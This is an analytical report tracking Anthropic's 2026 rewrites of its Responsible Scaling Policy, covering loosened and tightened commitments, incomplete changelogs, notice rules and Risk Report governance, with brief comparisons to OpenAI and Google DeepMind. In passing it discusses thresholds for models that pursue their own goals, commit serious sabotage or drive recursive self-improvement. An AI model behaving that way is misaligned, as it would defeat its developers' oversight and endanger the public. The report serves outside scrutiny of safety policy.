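Another part of SB 53 applies more clearly to the voluntary policies. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general might have a case if Anthropic stopped using a safeguard but left the promise to use it in the RSP. This rule would not require Anthropic to explain the change if it deleted the promise on the day it stopped using the safeguard, because the RSP would still be accurate.

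## The rewrites of 2026

Anthropic deleted the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy in its executive summary as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Its replacement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes a "voluntary framework" through which Anthropic aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs. Anthropic could meet that aim with a quite dangerous model if its benefits were large enough.

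Anthropic had revised the new text four more times by July. Google DeepMind published an update in April, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework.

### What Anthropic still promises on its own

The core of version 3.0 is a three-column table of capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following those recommendations.

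The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations widens as models become more dangerous. For models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet its own recommendation. For models that help create new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes, it recommends that developers protect model weights well enough to stop well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to send policymakers advice on detecting such threats.

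In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. They also don't cover a model that can help design new biological weapons but cannot speed up AI research, however far ahead Anthropic is.

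The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify them. If the company goes ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. That gives the trustees a veto, which they do not have over changes to the policy itself. Version 3.0 does not specify who decides whether the comparison with competitors played "a major role".

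### Looking for the commitments that ended

In its two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0, Anthropic describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a post for a summary of the changes and the thinking behind them. In the post, Anthropic offers to discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes". The previous clause required Anthropic to record "any differences" in a changelog, and the new one requires it to record "the differences". A link to a summary meets neither requirement. The changelog also now depends on a web page that Anthropic can edit or move without issuing a new version of the policy.

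The introduction to version 3.0 is more informative than the changelog. In it, Anthropic explains that its previous policy was to reduce risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, and that it has dropped this commitment. The table shows what a reader could learn from the two together.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Result | Mentioned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate safeguards or a pause, whatever competitors do | Delay promised in two competitive situations | Loosened | Yes |
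| At least ASL-4 security for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Comparable security recommended to the industry | Loosened | In general terms |
| Full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of improvements | Risk Report every three to six months, with no compute trigger | Mixed | Only the new reports |
| Procedures and exercises for pausing training | No commitment | Loosened | No |
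| All thresholds reconsidered whenever safeguards move up a level | No commitment | Loosened | No |
| Public text updated before a change takes effect | New text published by the day it takes effect | Loosened | No |
| Trust informed of risk decisions | Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Tightened | No |
| No outside review of a full risk report | Required for some reports on highly capable models | Tightened | As an aim |

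Anthropic disclosed the largest loosening clearly in the introduction, but the smaller ones are harder to find. Someone who read only the changelog could conclude that the main promise still stood. The October 2024 entry, which Anthropic reprints in every later version, refers to "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and no later entry withdraws that commitment.

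GovAI's comparison helped readers who had not read the 2023 document by restating the old pause commitment.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the total danger from AI depends on every leading developer. If a careful company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace of AI development. The company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe than if it had continued.

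Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Changing the rule early has some merit, because a company that rewrites its policy during a pause will be under much more pressure. However, the 2024 policy already had an exception for cases where a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept its promise until it needed that exception, and outsiders would then have known when it used the exception and for which threshold.

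Under version 3.0, readers have to look for that moment in the Risk Reports. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's models high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, how this affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This could tell readers more than the old exception would have, but much depends on the quality of the reports. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR was questioning the methodology of a Risk Report by late October.

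On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case showing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 has no such threshold, but Anthropic does not seem to have rewritten the policy to avoid that work, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. Version 3.0 also has a separate threshold for models that could commit serious sabotage, whether or not they can replace a researcher.

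### The new rule on notice

Since 2024, Anthropic had to update the public text before a change took effect, and both of its 2025 revisions kept that rule. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same wording.

Outsiders lose very little from the change, because the old rule set no minimum interval between publishing a version and applying it. Under the new rule, Anthropic can apply a version in the morning and publish it that evening. Its notices on the policy page for versions 3.0 to 3.3 are all dated the day the version took effect.

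Still, Anthropic loosened its rule for telling the public when it loosens the policy, and it did not mention this in the changelog, the introduction or the notice on its policy page. In the introduction, it described its governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP", which is fair for most of them but gives readers no reason to compare the two clauses.

### Four revisions in four and a half months

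Anthropic published version 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April, 3.3 on 26 May and 3.4 on 8 July. The changelog entries became more detailed, though they still omitted some changes.

| Version | Change | Result | In the changelog? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Mixed | Yes |
| 3.1 | Reviewers of Risk Reports need not be "separate" | Loosened | No |
| 3.1 | New test for which internal models a report covers | Mixed | No |
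| 3.2 | More powers for the Trust | Tightened | Yes |
| 3.3 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed | Yes, but not how it changed |
| 3.3 or 3.4 | Chemical and biological risks no longer bring an internal model into a report | Loosened | No |
| 3.4 | AI research threshold harder to cross | Loosened | Yes |
| 3.4 | Fewer employees guaranteed the unredacted report | Loosened | Yes |
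| 3.4 | Reports can omit the last 30 days | Loosened | Yes |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Tightened | Yes |
| 3.4 | Outside reviewers can each see only part of a report | Loosened | Yes, as a clarification |

**Version 3.1.** On its website, Anthropic described two "minor" updates to the policy, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. One update defined the AI research threshold more clearly, and the other confirmed that the company could pause development even when the policy did not require it. In the changelog, Anthropic also listed a change to how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes".

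The changelog entry on feedback is incomplete. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to examine each Risk Report. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and adds that it may use the feedback to improve the report. A reader of the entry would expect the addition but would not learn that the reviewers no longer have to be separate from the people who wrote the report.

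Anthropic did not list its change to which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 required a report to cover an unreleased model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Version 3.1 changed the comparison to models covered in earlier Risk Reports. For example, Anthropic might describe a dangerous internal model in one report, and its staff might then start using another that is about equally dangerous. If both posed significantly more risk than any public model, version 3.0 would require the next report to cover both, while version 3.1 would let it omit them unless Anthropic was using them for large-scale autonomous research.

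The new test can also be stricter, since it could apply to an internal model that is no riskier than a recent public model, if no report has covered that public model yet. Whichever effect matters more, a duty changed, and the changelog comes closest to recording this in its line about "minor edits for style or clarity". In its notice that day, Anthropic promised to log all further changes on its website and in the changelog.

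**Version 3.2** gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on model training, tests, safeguards and its risk analysis. The briefings partly restore what the Trust lost in 2024, when it stopped receiving quarterly reports on how the policy was working. But quarterly updates on possible violations still go only to the board. A review the Trust demands can be private, so outsiders might never hear of it.

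In the changelog for version 3.3, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers could tell from this that the threshold had changed, but not whether it had become easier or harder to cross.

The threshold now requires more ability from the model but less potential damage from the weapon. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace scarce specialists, of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of them. The weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. A model that helped a team considerably but could not replace the specialist might have crossed only the old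 threshold.

By July, Anthropic had also stopped counting chemical and biological abilities when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model. Version 3.1 counted risks from every threshold, but version 3.4 counts only the risks of misalignment and automated research. If Anthropic had an unreleased model that could replace a leading weapons specialist but posed no new risk of either kind, it would not have to include the model in a Risk Report or publish an analysis of it within 30 days. Anthropic may have made the change because the public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach, although employees and thieves might still reach it. The changelog entries for versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 do not mention the change.

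The entry for version 3.4 is the best in Anthropic's changelog. It lists five changes, explains most of them, and leaves little doubt about the direction of the most important ones.

The AI research threshold changed for the second time in just over three months. Under version 3.1, Anthropic's models could cross it if AI doubled the pace of progress compared with what it would be without AI. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute used to grow ninefold a year without help from AI, but now grows ninefold with that help and would grow only threefold without it. At the slower rate, ninefold growth would take two years (3 × 3), so AI has doubled the pace and the models could cross the version 3.1 threshold. Version 3.4 would require 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9).

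Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which progress keeps accelerating, and that steady progress is not evidence of this. The argument is reasonable, and models would still cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. But the threshold also determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply and when a heavily redacted report needs an outside review, so raising it postpones both.

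Anthropic also guaranteed the full Risk Report to fewer employees. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive it, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a "minimally-redacted" copy. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely as the company grows.

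This affects outsiders because the policy relies on employees to check the public version. An outside review can become mandatory if the redactions hide something important, and Anthropic writes that many employees will be able to object in that case. Two hundred people may be enough for this check, but the policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses them, and an employee who sees only the redacted copy cannot judge what is missing.

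Anthropic's word for one of the five changes, "clarifies", is misleading. Version 3.4 lets several outside reviewers examine different sections of a report, as long as every section has a reviewer. In version 3.1, each reviewer was to receive the whole report apart from legally necessary redactions. Dividing the work lets specialists concentrate on what they know, but it also means no single outsider has to see the whole argument.

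The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, with headings for the two revised thresholds, the coverage dates, the redactions and the review process.

### Which versions have redlines

Anthropic added version 3.3 and its redline to the policy page on 26 May, but the page still had no redlines for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

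The redlines make the gaps in Anthropic's changelog less serious. Anyone who opened the redline for version 3.1 could see the new test for internal models, which the changelog did not list. A redline would probably be less useful for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, since it would show most of the old text crossed out and most of the new text underlined. A table matching each old commitment with its replacement would help more. The lack of a redline for version 2.1 is harder to excuse, because the revision was short and a redline would have exposed the edits missing from its changelog.

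Anthropic sets out its goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to keep past versions available. It makes no such promise about the policy, which contains its commitments.

### Goals that change without a policy revision

Version 3.0 introduced the Roadmap, which the RSP's change procedure does not cover. Anthropic describes its contents as "public goals" and "not hard commitments".

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security, which are detailed in the Roadmap. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved the target date for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted the staff and resources for a broader effort to improve security, which it expected to do more good. It also reported that early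 discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic revised its policy when it replaced the requirement with research projects, but not when it delayed them.

Anthropic's explanation is specific, and its decision may well have been right. But a company can nearly always describe a missed date as a change of priorities, so outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken even its promise to strive not to lower goals it cannot reach.

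On the same day, Anthropic decided not to set a new goal for data retention, meaning how long it keeps records that could help it detect misuse. It had finished an internal report on the subject on 29 March and promised that within six weeks it would either set a further goal or announce that it would not, a deadline it met. It said that a major project was already under way and that a public target date would not help.

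The Roadmap's list of updates includes both decisions and the reasons for them. The notices on the policy page mention neither, although Anthropic announced there in April that it had completed two Roadmap goals. The difference may be that the April notice also covered version 3.1. Still, someone who read only the policy page would have learned about the completed goals but not the postponement.

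Anthropic moves Roadmap goals to the archive once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" them, but it decides which modifications are meaningful. The public Roadmap also has redactions, so outsiders might not see a change to a redacted goal. The Roadmap can also lag behind the policy. In June it still described the threshold for novel weapons in wording that version 3.3 of the policy had replaced in May.

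Other documents connected to the policy follow no common rule on notice. In February, Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting violations, which it posted publicly on 24 March. The delay did little harm because the new policy gave employees more ways to report problems, but Anthropic could not have changed the RSP itself by telling staff first and the public later.

Version 3.4 is the latest version of the RSP we found, but Anthropic has kept making promises elsewhere. In its Roadmap of 19 October, the company planned to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In late November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that it would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Amodei, *We Must Pace the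 Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

These steps are stricter than anything the RSP clearly required at the time, but they are also easier to reverse. The 14-day wait, for example, is not in the RSP, so the RSP's change procedure would not require a board vote, a changelog entry or public notice if Anthropic shortened it to seven days.

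### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, sixteen months after it published version 2. The framework did not require this notice, which gave outsiders time to save the old text and list its commitments. But critics had no draft to object to, just as they had none before the 2025 revision. Version 2 is still the latest version found.

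The first yearly review under version 2 was due by April 2026. OpenAI does not have to publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether that review or later events led to the rewrite.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has announced new rules outside the framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. It also cut off live internet access during frontier training. These rules appear to tighten its practice. But they have the same weakness as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the framework's procedure for changes does not apply to them unless OpenAI also adds them to the framework. When the new framework appears, any comparison should therefore include the November announcement as well as version 2.

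Google DeepMind made the smallest change of the three. It published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, with the security changes described earlier, about seven months after version 3.0, so it kept its promise to update the framework at least once a year. If the year runs from the latest version, the next update is due by 17 April 2027, and outsiders will be able to see whether the company meets that date.
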